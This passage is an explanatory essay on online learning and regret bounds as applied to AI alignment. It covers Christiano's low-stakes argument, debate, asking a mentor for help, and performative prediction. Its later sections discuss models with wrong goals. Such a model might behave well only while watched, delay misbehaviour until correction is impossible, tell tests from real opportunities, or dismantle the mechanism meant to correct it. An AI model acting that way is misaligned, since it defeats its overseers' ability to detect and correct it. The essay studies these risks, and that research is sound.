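The proof that it works needs three assumptions. The losses and the set of allowed weights must be convex, no two points in the set may be more than D apart, and the slope may never be longer than G. The proof follows the squared distance between the learner's weights and u. Moving back into the allowed set never increases this distance, so

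‖θ_(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η g_t · (θ_t − u) + η²G²

A convex loss never falls below its tangent, which means that ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ g_t · (θ_t − u). Substituting this and rearranging gives

ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ (‖θ_t − u‖² − ‖θ_(t+1) − u‖²) / 2η + ηG²/2

In other words, whenever the learner does much worse than u, the update brings it closer to u, and this can happen only so many times. When the inequality is added up over all T steps, the distances cancel except for the first and the last, which leaves

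Regret ≤ D²/2η + ηG²T/2

The step size η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives the bound

Regret ≤ DG√T

If DG is 1, the regret is at most 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the bound on average regret per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Orabona proves that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The step size depends on T, which a developer may not know in advance. However, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* shows that a step size that shrinks over time raises the bound only to 1.5 · DG√T.

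### When the best model moves

Under concept shift, a learner can have low regret relative to a fixed model and still make many mistakes. As an extreme case, suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped halfway through the sequence. A model that is right about every picture before the swap is wrong about every picture after it. If the mix of pictures stays the same, every fixed model is wrong half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time has zero regret.

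A more demanding standard compares the learner with a sequence of models, u_1 to u_T, that can change along with the right answers. The bound then depends on how far this sequence travels, P = Σ ‖u_(t+1) − u_t‖. According to *Universal Online Convex Optimization with Minimax Optimal Second-Order Dynamic Regret* (2019), online gradient descent with the best constant step size achieves

Regret ≤ G√(T · (D² + 2DP))

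and no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If P is zero, this is the earlier bound. With D and G both equal to 1 and a million decisions, the bound is 1,000 if the best model stays still, about 1,700 if it crosses the whole allowed set once, and about 14,000 if it does so 100 times.

Updating can therefore handle occasional changes, but steady drift is harder. If the best model moves a distance δ at every step, then P is about δT and the bound on average regret approaches G√(2Dδ). For δ = 0.001 this is about 0.045 per decision, whether T is a million or 100 million, so total regret can grow in proportion to T.

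Drift also changes the best step size. The standard bound for a fixed step size, restated in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026), has one term that grows with P/η and another that grows with ηT. Small steps follow the moving target too slowly, and large ones let each example change the model too much. Under steady drift the best step size settles at a constant, so if a developer lets the step size shrink toward zero, the model will eventually fall behind. The right value is difficult to find by trial and error because, as Orabona points out, the learner gets only one pass through the data stream.

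### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Christiano applied these ideas to AI safety in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). Alignment here means building AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making a model pursue that objective reliably on unfamiliar inputs. The argument has four premises:

1. Any small number of the model's decisions matters very little, and only its average behaviour over long periods counts.
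2. The developer can collect new data and retrain the model before serious harm accumulates. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.
3. The training objective is good, so a model that scores well on it does what people want.
4. Gradient descent finds a model that scores well.

After a shift, the model may behave badly for a while, but its mistakes do little harm, and it eventually adapts as the developer keeps training it on the new inputs. Christiano concludes that in this setting nobody needs to worry about distribution shift as such. The main remaining difficulty is constructing a good objective that is also easy enough to optimise.

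In the formal version, U_t(y) is the expected value of the outcome if the model gives output y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. ρ is the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs, so it is the most that any one decision can matter, including its later consequences. The latency k is the number of decisions the model makes before data about a given decision have changed its weights. Christiano's target is a total value over T decisions within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(…) means "at most a constant times".

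This definition turns a problem about whole histories into one about single decisions. Suppose there are three decisions. Let AAA be the value when the aligned model A makes all of them, MAA the value when the actual model M makes the first and A the other two, and so on. Then

AAA − MMM = (AAA − MAA) + (MAA − MMA) + (MMA − MMM)

Each bracket is at most ρ, because it compares two histories that differ only in which model makes one decision. The total shortfall is a sum of one-step losses, and a regret bound limits this kind of sum. If the developer could measure U_t, the loss were convex, and the aligned model stayed fixed, gradient descent would reach the target.

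### How long the bound takes to become informative

The bound is useful only if it is smaller than the worst possible loss, ρT. Suppose ρ is €1, k is 1,000 and the constant is 1. The table compares Christiano's bound with a tighter one, ρ√(kT), which holds for convex losses.

| Decisions (T) | Worst possible loss | Bound ρk√T | Bound ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €10,000 | €100,000 | €3,162 |
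| 1 million | €1 million | €1 million | €31,623 |
| 100 million | €100 million | €10 million | €316,228 |
| 10 billion | €10 billion | €100 million | €3.16 million |

At a million decisions, Christiano's bound equals the worst possible loss, so it is uninformative. At 100 million, it is 10% of that loss. In general, the bound becomes informative only when the number of decisions, T, exceeds k².

The tighter bound comes from handling the delay with k copies of the learner that take turns. Each copy handles every k-th decision, so it always has the label for its last decision before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has a regret of at most DG√(T/k), so their total regret is at most k · DG√(T/k) = DG√(kT). This bound becomes informative once T is somewhat larger than k.

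Slow labels weaken both bounds. If the imaginary bank handles 100,000 payments a day and waits 60 days for disputes, k is 6 million. With the constant set to 1, which may be optimistic for a network with billions of weights, Christiano's bound would take about a million years to become informative. The tighter bound would fall below 10% of the worst loss after 600 million payments, or roughly 16 years. The bank's model would probably learn much faster than these worst-case bounds imply, but the bounds give the bank little assurance during the period when it needs it.

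Delay also increases the regret that drift can cause. The same rotation trick, applied to a moving comparison model, gives a bound on average regret that approaches G√(2Dδk). The product δk is roughly how far the best model moves while the developer waits for labels and retrains. With D and G equal to 1, a movement of just 0.005 during that delay gives a bound of 0.1 per decision. A busier service makes more decisions before each update, but the best model moves less between decisions, so the two effects cancel. For fixed D and G, the bound therefore depends on how fast the right answers change compared with how fast corrected weights reach the deployed model.

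### Whether the stakes are really low

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at DeepMind, did not expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in practice, but liked it as a way to set distribution shift aside for now. Shah at first thought there were other equally clean ways to divide the problem, such as assuming that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano replied that it is unclear what this assumption means when several rewards fit the training data but differ on new inputs.

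After the exchange, Shah's main reason for preferring the low-stakes version was that it is an assumption about the environment, not the AI system. Researchers who assume that part of their algorithm works can easily end up hiding the whole difficulty in that part. It is harder to do this with an assumption about the environment. Christiano conceded that it is still possible to some extent, because U_t depends partly on how the developer trains the model.

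A developer can also create low-stakes conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use internally. In the example, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Throughout deployment, the company checks every action and keeps retraining the agent. Sabotaging the research would take a certain minimum number of bad actions, and the company has to show that the agent's error rate is too low for that many to occur in one run.

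Online updating can undermine this argument. Buhl and colleagues note that continued training may make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent may need fewer bad actions to do serious harm. In Christiano's terms, ρ may rise during deployment while the developer still uses the old value in calculations. The latency k may rise too, because it counts decisions rather than hours. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model instead of one, and still updates it nightly, has raised k a thousandfold.

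For some decisions, even one mistake does serious harm. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a system that works well but, once in every quadrillion decisions, tries to kill everyone. A limit on average loss does not protect against irreversible harm, or against a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

### Neural networks are not convex

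The proof for online gradient descent uses convexity to show that a step that lowers the latest loss brings the learner closer to the better model u. In a neural network, such a step may lead away from u, and the rest of the proof then fails. Christiano acknowledges this and gives several reasons not to worry much about it.

If gradient descent cannot find the best weights, that limits aligned and unaligned models alike. The regret bound would then be relative to the best model that gradient descent can find. Christiano thinks such a bound is plausible, though the argument for it is only heuristic. Any satisfactory alignment method would also require showing that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the regret argument needs. The experiments Christiano knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with the theory.

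Gradient descent trains neural networks well in practice without a proof, so the online case may not need one either. But this experience comes mostly from fixed datasets, and Orabona warns that an algorithm can do well on these and still fail on particular sequences. Researchers discovered such failures in Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, after it was in wide use. Comparing updating with the best model that gradient descent can find also doesn't show how good that model is. A network that has already learned a bad strategy may be hard to train into a good one, like the models of Mishra and colleagues that kept choosing option A after corrective training.

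### The wrong comparison

Regret bounds normally compare the learner with one fixed model. Christiano's argument instead compares it at each step with an aligned model of matching ability, which changes as the learner improves. To address this, Christiano suggests that similar methods can produce bounds relative to the best modified version of the learner, or that the most capable aligned model from the end of training can be the standard throughout, although that model is probably harder to match.

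One commenter on the essay made the more basic objection that the learner's regret should be measured against whatever the developer would otherwise have used, even if that is people or a different kind of system. A small fraud model may have zero regret relative to every network of its size and still be worse than the bank's human investigators. In that case, low regret would show that the updating worked, but not that deploying the model was a good idea.

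*Online guarantees and AI control* gives a more troubling example. Suppose we know only that a predictor does at least as well as a person in total. It may be far better than people at predicting some trivial detail, and each success there lets it get an important question wrong and still match a person's total score.

Suppose a person and a predictor each answer the same million questions, 1,000 of which matter. The person gets 10% of both the important and the trivial questions wrong, for a total of 100,000 mistakes. The predictor gets 5% of the trivial questions and all of the important ones wrong, for a total of 50,950. It makes about half as many mistakes as the person but is useless for the decisions that matter.

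Christiano considered this behaviour very unnatural for a predictor and proposed comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a team that uses the predictor for trivial questions and the person for important ones. In this example the team would make 50,050 mistakes, so the predictor has a regret of 900 relative to it. This comparison exposes the problem, but a regret bound of √T would still allow it, because the square root of a million is 1,000. Weighting the important questions more heavily doesn't help, since it raises ρ and therefore the bound. A bound of ρ√T allows about √T mistakes of the worst possible kind, so if fewer decisions than that are important, the model can get all of them wrong. Christiano called the approach "unsatisfying", and the low-stakes essay avoids the problem by assuming that no such small group of decisions matters.

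Ordinary training on the average loss can have the same effect. A fraud model can improve on small purchases while it gets worse on a few very large transfers.

### Rewards and labels

Christiano's formal argument is about reinforcement learning. The training signal is an estimate of the value U_t of the model's output, and the model sometimes has to act at random to learn the value of other outputs. A label contains more information than this signal. If a question has ten possible answers, a score of "wrong" still leaves nine possibilities, while a label identifies the correct answer.

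A label also lets the developer calculate how any other model would have done on the same input, without deploying it. According to *Online guarantees and AI control*, regret with labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of models in the comparison class (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7). With rewards, it can grow in proportion to the number itself, because the learner may have to try each model to find out how good it is. Supervised updating should therefore adapt to a shift with fewer mistakes than learning from rewards, if the labels are available and correct.

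But a label does not show how much a decision mattered. Unless the bank weights the loss by the size of the payment, a mistake on a $5 purchase counts as much in training as one on a $50,000 transfer. If the label is always the most valuable output, each wrong answer does at most ρ harm, so limiting the number of errors still limits the total harm. This reasoning fails if the best output depends on later consequences that the labeller did not consider.

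The advantage of labels also disappears when the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. In the foreword to Orabona's book, the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter whose users give feedback only on the emails that reach their inbox. Similarly, the bank gets feedback only on the payments it doesn't block. Letting through some payments it would otherwise block is the kind of experimentation that reinforcement learning requires.

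### What overseers can label

In the low-stakes setting, the success of updating depends on the training signal. One commenter on Christiano's essay observed that the low-stakes assumption removes less of the difficulty than it seems to. The model can adapt to unfamiliar inputs gradually, but the training signal has to be right about those inputs from the start, so someone or something must correctly label cases that nobody foresaw.

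How serious this is depends on where the labels come from. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the dispute itself is the label, so it is as valid for a new kind of fraud as for an old one. A human labeller has to recognise the new case. People can often do this, but not always. A doctor who hasn't read the latest guideline will label last year's recommendation as correct, and the updates will then preserve the outdated answer. The risk is greatest when another model supplies the labels, because new cases may fall outside its training distribution as well as that of the model it is meant to correct.

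Other tasks are too hard for people to judge at all. In the interview with Filan, Christiano distinguished between tasks people can demonstrate, tasks they can evaluate but not demonstrate, and tasks they can neither demonstrate nor evaluate. Writing an infrastructure bill is an example of the third kind. A person who asks an AI system to write one may be unable to tell which of two drafts is better, and may have asked in order to find out.

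Waiting for results can make evaluation easier. In Christiano's example of an AI system that writes emails, the user can rate an email before it goes out, wait for the reply, or look back after three years and ask whether the system helped to build a friendship. Later judgments rely less on the user's foresight, but they also give the system more opportunity to manipulate the measure of success, and they increase latency. If waiting for a reply raises k from 100 to 10,000, the tighter bound becomes ten times as large and Christiano's becomes 100 times as large.

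Consistently wrong labels are harder to deal with than missing ones. *Online guarantees and AI control* considers training a system on questions to which people know the answers and then using it on questions to which they don't. The system may learn to give the correct answer or the answer its labellers would give, and if the two always agree on the training data, the data cannot distinguish them. A test cannot distinguish them either, because the developer could also train on any data that revealed the difference. A model that copies its labellers' mistakes perfectly has no loss on their labels, so its measured regret is low.

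Such errors change the mathematics. Buhl and colleagues expect random labelling errors to average out over training, but not systematic ones. They let ε′ stand for the fraction of decisions that remain wrong because of an imperfect training signal, and suggest that the bound then becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term, which comes from labelling errors, grows in proportion to T. Suppose again that ρ is €1, k is 1,000 and the constants are 1, and that ε′ is 1%. The two terms are then equal at 10 billion decisions, at €100 million each, and beyond that the second term is larger. With the tighter bound for delayed feedback, the second term is larger after only 10 million decisions. Further updating cannot reduce this term unless the labels improve.

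Small systematic errors can also add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage if people did not understand the steps, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Every decision would be low-stakes, and retraining would not help, because the labellers would have approved each one. In the interview, Christiano compared the result to being a rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything, and who cannot find out why or whom to hold responsible.

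Buhl and colleagues propose to improve the signal through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller claims until a human judge only has to decide a simple one. Experiments have found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information that the judges lack, such as the text of a story. The benefit has not carried over to cases where judges and debaters have similar information, which are closer to the problem of judging a more capable system's reasoning. Training people to judge better and testing them on questions with known answers may also help, but skill at judging mathematics may not extend to judging research plans.

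One later reviewer of Christiano's essay thought existing techniques were good enough to call the low-stakes problem essentially solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. But Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their own argument was not strong with current techniques. The optimistic view is reasonable for tasks like detecting card fraud, where cardholders eventually report most of the mistakes, but it is much less convincing for a research agent whose papers nobody at the company can fully check.

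## Mistakes made before the correction arrives

Online updating corrects a model only after it has made a mistake. If the mistake does irreversible harm, the correction comes too late, and a low error rate is little protection. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If each mistake independently has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

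The error rate can even fall toward zero while disaster becomes almost certain. A regret bound of √T allows about √T mistakes in T decisions. If each again has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the figures are:

| Decisions | Mistakes | Error rate | Chance of no irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

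One critic pointed out to Christiano that a learner with a good record, whose regret is 1,000 below its bound, could still get the next 1,000 decisions wrong without violating the guarantee. Christiano agreed, and added that a deployed system could perform arbitrarily badly until its developer trained it on corrective data, and that such training is generally impossible after a catastrophe. When mistakes can be irreversible, the developer therefore has to limit the total risk over all decisions rather than the average.

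### Asking before acting

A learner that can discover what an action does only by trying it cannot reliably avoid irreversible mistakes. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so it has to guess, and it can't undo its choice.

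Most theoretical work avoids the problem of unrecoverable errors by assuming there are none, for instance because someone resets the agent from time to time. Some work instead gives the agent a safe strategy or a list of forbidden actions in advance. The agent could also ask for help, as a surgical robot might ask the doctor supervising it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. At each step t, the agent receives an input x_t. It either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action as the mentor sees it, m(x_t). The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, so the agent's regret is

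Regret = Π μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

where both products run over all T steps. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. These are labels, but they arrive before the agent acts, whereas DAgger's expert labels situations that the learner has already reached.

As T grows, the agent's total regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help should both shrink to zero. Regret is measured against the mentor, so low regret guarantees only that the agent is about as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each decision would have only a 0.005% chance of getting through a million decisions safely, and an agent with the same odds would have no regret.

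To decide when to ask, the agent needs some way to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that similar inputs call for similar actions:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. If the agent faces x but copies what the mentor did for x′, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between them. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, the increase is at most 0.1 percentage points.

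### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Even under this assumption, no method can always meet both goals. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any method that asks the mentor about a vanishing share of decisions. This means that in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides a line of possible inputs into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. Knowing the safe action in one section gives the agent no information about the other sections.

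Suppose that L is 1, a million decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it chooses the wrong action on about 450,000 decisions. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

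In this result, the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, so there is no distribution shift, and the agent may even know the inputs in advance. The difficulty is that the mentor's behaviour is too irregular for the agent to learn from a few questions.

### When asking for help works

The positive result assumes that this irregularity is limited. The agent must know a class of policies (rules that assign an action to every input) that includes the mentor's policy, and one of two further conditions must hold.

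The first condition combines a finite VC dimension with "smooth" inputs. For two possible actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. The class of policies that block all payments above some amount has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy blocks a $10 payment and allows a $20 one. Smoothness means that an opponent may choose the distribution of each input but cannot concentrate it on a few values. No set of inputs can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, where σ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

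The second condition lets the opponent choose the exact inputs but requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Many simple classes don't meet this requirement. The payment thresholds don't meet it if amounts can take any value, because the opponent can always choose another amount between the largest known to be safe and the smallest known to be fraudulent.

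Under either condition, an algorithm with two parts meets both goals:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class. It asks the mentor about a random sample of inputs and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. On other inputs, it draws a policy at random according to the weights.
2. Before following that policy, the agent looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks.

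The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the harm from each. Over T decisions with n-dimensional inputs, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)), while the added risk per mistake shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+1)). The regret is their product and shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). With one dimension and a million decisions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes 100 mistakes that each add 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of 1%. It asks for help on about 10% of decisions.

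With ten dimensions, however, the same formulas give a regret of about 0.52, and the agent asks on 72% of decisions. Bringing this share down to 10% would take 10^42 decisions. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do much better, but neural networks commonly represent their inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The algorithm may also have to track an impossible number of policies, up to about 10^56 to approximate a class with a VC dimension of 10 at the accuracy used in the one-dimensional example. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the algorithm isn't practical for large models.

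### Asking for help under severe shift

Covariate shift is the easier case. When inputs become unfamiliar, the algorithm finds no similar example and asks the mentor, which is the right response. However, this means more questions. One term in the bound on their number is proportional to the spread of the inputs raised to the power n, the number of input dimensions, so doubling the spread multiplies that term by eight in three dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. If the imaginary bank opened in a new country, its investigators might face thousands of questions on the first day, but the theorem assumes that the mentor always answers at once.

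It also assumes that the mentor still knows what to do. The regret bound compares the agent with the mentor, so if the investigators do not understand fraud in the new country either, the agent can match them and still fail.

Concept shift is worse because the inputs may look familiar. When fraudsters start buying $50 gift cards, the agent finds many similar purchases that the mentor approved, so it has no reason to ask. The random questions might eventually reveal the change, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the mentor's policy to stay the same. The bank could add the date to each input, so that old purchases gradually become less similar to new ones, but the spread of the inputs would then grow for as long as the system runs. If it grows in proportion to T, the bound on questions exceeds the number of decisions and no longer limits how often the agent asks.

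Smoothness can also fail, because an attacker who finds one payment that the model wrongly approves can submit it repeatedly, and smoothness rules out such concentrated inputs. The second condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, allows these attacks but excludes even simple payment thresholds. Plaut and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension is enough against an opponent who chooses exact inputs for at least some classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension, but they leave open whether it is always enough.

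Finally, the guarantee depends on how similarity is measured. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in a new place looks almost the same as before but calls for a different action, so an agent that measured similarity by the pixels on the screen would not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable representation exists, and they suggest that existing detectors of off-distribution inputs could supply the measure. The guarantee then holds only if the detector picks up the differences that change what the agent should do. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They prove that if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, no method could avoid all mistakes while asking few questions, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

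### Environments with no way back

Safety alone is not enough, since a self-driving car could avoid all crashes by staying parked. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. It also lets the agent's actions determine its next situation, and some situations may be impossible to leave.

This requires a different definition of regret. The standard one compares the learner with other models on the inputs the learner received. After a car has driven into a ravine, it receives only inputs from the bottom of the ravine, where no model can do much better, so its regret stops growing. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards that the mentor and the agent collect when they act separately from the same starting point. A mentor who stayed on the road would keep collecting rewards, so the agent's regret would keep growing.

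The main theorem states that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the earlier work also has average regret on reward that shrinks to zero, while still asking on a vanishing share of decisions. This result depends on the algorithm never observing the payoffs, which means its safety guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The theorem therefore does not imply that every safe strategy earns a high reward.

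One of these functions can measure how much the situations that follow the agent's action differ from those that follow the mentor's. If the guarantee holds for this function, the differences over all T steps add up to some small number δ. The probability that the agent and the mentor end up on different paths is then at most about δ, and if they do, the agent loses at most T in reward. For a million steps and δ = 0.01, the expected loss is at most about 10,000, or 1% of the maximum.

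Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for environments with irreversible actions. It requires local generalization for the effects of actions as well as for rewards, and the conditions of the earlier algorithm still apply. In this setting, smoothness means that no action can lead to a single exact outcome with certainty. Many computer programs violate this condition, so an agent working with software would often have to rely on the more restrictive Littlestone condition.

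### Checking risky choices in advance

An earlier model, based on an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, replaces the mentor with safe tests. In this bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees results only for the one it picks. Each option has a reward R between 0 and 1 and a probability C of catastrophe, and both may change at every step. The net payoff is R − C/τ, where τ is the tolerance for risk and might be as small as 10^−20.

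The regret of ordinary bandit algorithms is proportional to the range of payoffs, which is about 10^20 here. To avoid this, the learner can test a choice before using it. A test reveals the reward and the risk but earns nothing, while real use earns the payoff without revealing it. The learner also caps the penalty for catastrophe at z during training and always tests choices whose risk is at least zτ. Over T decisions, both the regret and the number of tests then grow at most as T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. For a million decisions, this is 100,000 before constants.

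If z is 10, no choice in real use has a risk above 10^−19, so the total risk over a million decisions is at most 10^−13. But this guarantee depends on information the learner has at the start. The model gives the learner estimates of how often each choice needs testing, which must never be too low, and one option must always be completely safe. Standing still might be such an option for some systems, but not for a car on a motorway. After a severe shift, the old estimates may be too low for the new inputs, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

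### Errors that disable the correction

Christiano does not apply the regret argument to catastrophic errors either. In an exchange, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, disagreed about how closely training can make a model follow its developer's intentions. Yudkowsky argued that gradient descent leaves "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning ordinary-looking inputs on which the network departs from the intended behaviour. He expects a powerful system to run into them often, because it searches for unusual solutions.

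Christiano replied that developers can train the system on whatever unusual inputs it produces and repeat this until errors are rare. The problem is harder when even a few errors are too many, for example because the system might dismantle the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. For this case, Christiano hopes to find a model that never fails catastrophically on any input. The model would only have to keep a wide margin between its actions and anything irreversible, not match human intentions exactly. This assumes that keeping the margin is not much harder than doing the task without it, and that training can distinguish models that keep it from models that do not.

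One critic doubted that catastrophe can be treated separately when an AI system helps with something as large as preventing a nuclear war. Developers could divide the work into many small decisions and have copies of the system vote on each, but copies with the same weights tend to fail on the same inputs. If 11 copies each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always fail together. Many small decisions may then go wrong in the same direction at once. The critic's objection seems serious because Christiano himself warned about a world that deteriorates in small steps.

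### Models with the wrong goal

The theorems on asking for help treat mistakes as accidents. A competent model may also do harm because it learned the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralization. Inner alignment is the task of making a model's learned goal match its training objective.

Evan Hubinger argues that online updating does not make a wrong goal less likely. At step t, an online learner's weights come from training on steps 1 to t − 1. A model trained on the same steps in a laboratory and deployed at step t would have the same weights, and therefore the same goal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes continual learning as dissolving the boundary between training and deployment, whereas in Hubinger's argument the boundary moves forward one step with every update. The main difference is that laboratory training usually takes place in isolation, while online training takes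 place in the world. This makes online training more dangerous, because the model may take an unrecoverable action before an update corrects it.

The equivalence is correct, but it applies only to two models trained on the same data. A developer deciding whether to freeze a model has to compare the frozen model with one that keeps training on new data. Those data may contain examples that separate the right goal from the wrong one, as a few levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun training. Online updating may therefore improve a model's goal by supplying better data, but doing the updates during deployment does not in itself improve the goal.

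Natural selection is a rough analogy for online updating. It has acted on humans continually, yet most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible. One participant in a later discussion said the outcome should depend on how fast training proceeds relative to changes in the environment, and wished someone would model this. The bounds for a moving comparison model describe this relationship for ordinary errors, but not for changes in a model's goals.

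### Whether delay is good

A model whose aims differ from its developers' has reason to behave well while they can still correct it. The person whose question prompted Hubinger's argument accepted that updating doesn't change the probability of a wrong goal, but thought it might still make a catastrophe less likely. Frequent updates change a misbehaving model sooner than a human decision to shut it down would, and the model may recognise this threat more easily, so it might put off misbehaving.

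Hubinger agreed that this could happen but did not think it was necessarily good. If a model misbehaves early, its developers get a warning while people can still repair the damage. A model with the wrong goal will probably act on it at some point anyway, even if it has to choose the moment at random. By then it may be more capable and have more responsibility.

Which effect matters more depends on whether anyone would notice and investigate the early misbehaviour. Online updating could make an investigation less likely, because once a labeller marks a harmful answer as wrong, the next gradient step may remove the behaviour before anyone asks why it occurred. Delay would be more useful if developers had another way to discover the model's goal in the meantime, such as examining its internal workings.

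Hubinger also identified a shift especially hard to remove, from situations where a model could not gain by misbehaving to situations where it could. Developers can try to simulate opportunities to gain by misbehaving in training. But if the model can tell simulated opportunities from real ones, its good behaviour in the simulations is weak evidence of how it will behave in real situations, and the first real example may come too late to serve as a correction.

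### Is a wrong goal a problem of distribution shift?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth regards inner misalignment as a problem of systems in which training fixes the weights before all the relevant information is available. In an exchange with Hubinger, Wentworth proposed testing whether a problem is inner misalignment by asking if it would remain were the developer to optimise all the weights at the moment of use instead of training them beforehand. If it would, Wentworth would blame the training objective and not count the problem as inner misalignment.

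Hubinger rejected this definition. Inner alignment concerns whether the learned goal matches the training objective, and a mismatch can exist without any difference between training and deployment. Hubinger's example was an agent that repeatedly acts, receives a reward and takes one gradient step. This is ordinary reinforcement learning without a deployment phase, so it can produce a model with a goal of its own if ordinary reinforcement learning can.

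Wentworth answered that the test meant optimising the weights completely before every action, not taking one gradient step per decision. Complete optimisation would overwrite anything the model had learned earlier. Hubinger questioned whether full convergence at a single step made sense, but agreed that if Wentworth meant choosing the policy with the highest possible expected reward, any remaining problem would lie in the objective.

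Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Hubinger and Wentworth agree about an ideal optimiser, and Wentworth accepts that complete optimisation before every action would take too much computation in practice. Real online updating is much closer to Hubinger's example, because each gradient step starts from the weights that earlier training produced. Mishra and colleagues found that the effects of that earlier training can survive correction.

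Complete optimisation would not solve every case either. If two goals have earned the same reward in all the data so far, as they did in CoinRun, even an optimiser with unlimited computing power has no basis for choosing between them. It needs an example in which they earn different rewards, and if the first such example is a catastrophe, the label arrives too late to prevent it.

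## Training data shaped by the model and its users

A correction that arrives in time may still rest on data that the model has influenced. In a feedback loop, the model acts, people respond, and the developer trains the next version on their responses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky applicants more interest, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Those defaults then enter the training data and appear to confirm the model's predictions.

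Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical model that rated asthmatic patients as being at low risk from pneumonia. Their risk was low because doctors already treated them more aggressively, so if a hospital had relied on the model to treat them less, the prediction would have become wrong.

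Krueger and colleagues call a shift "auto-induced" if the system's own behaviour causes it. A crash-prediction model trained in summer faces a shift when roads become snowy, but this shift is not auto-induced because the model doesn't cause the snow. Some auto-induced shifts are desirable, such as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that change what they predict "performative". In their theory, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears while a model with weights θ is in service. The developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the best model for them and deploys that one:

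θ_(t+1) = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. The main theorem states that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

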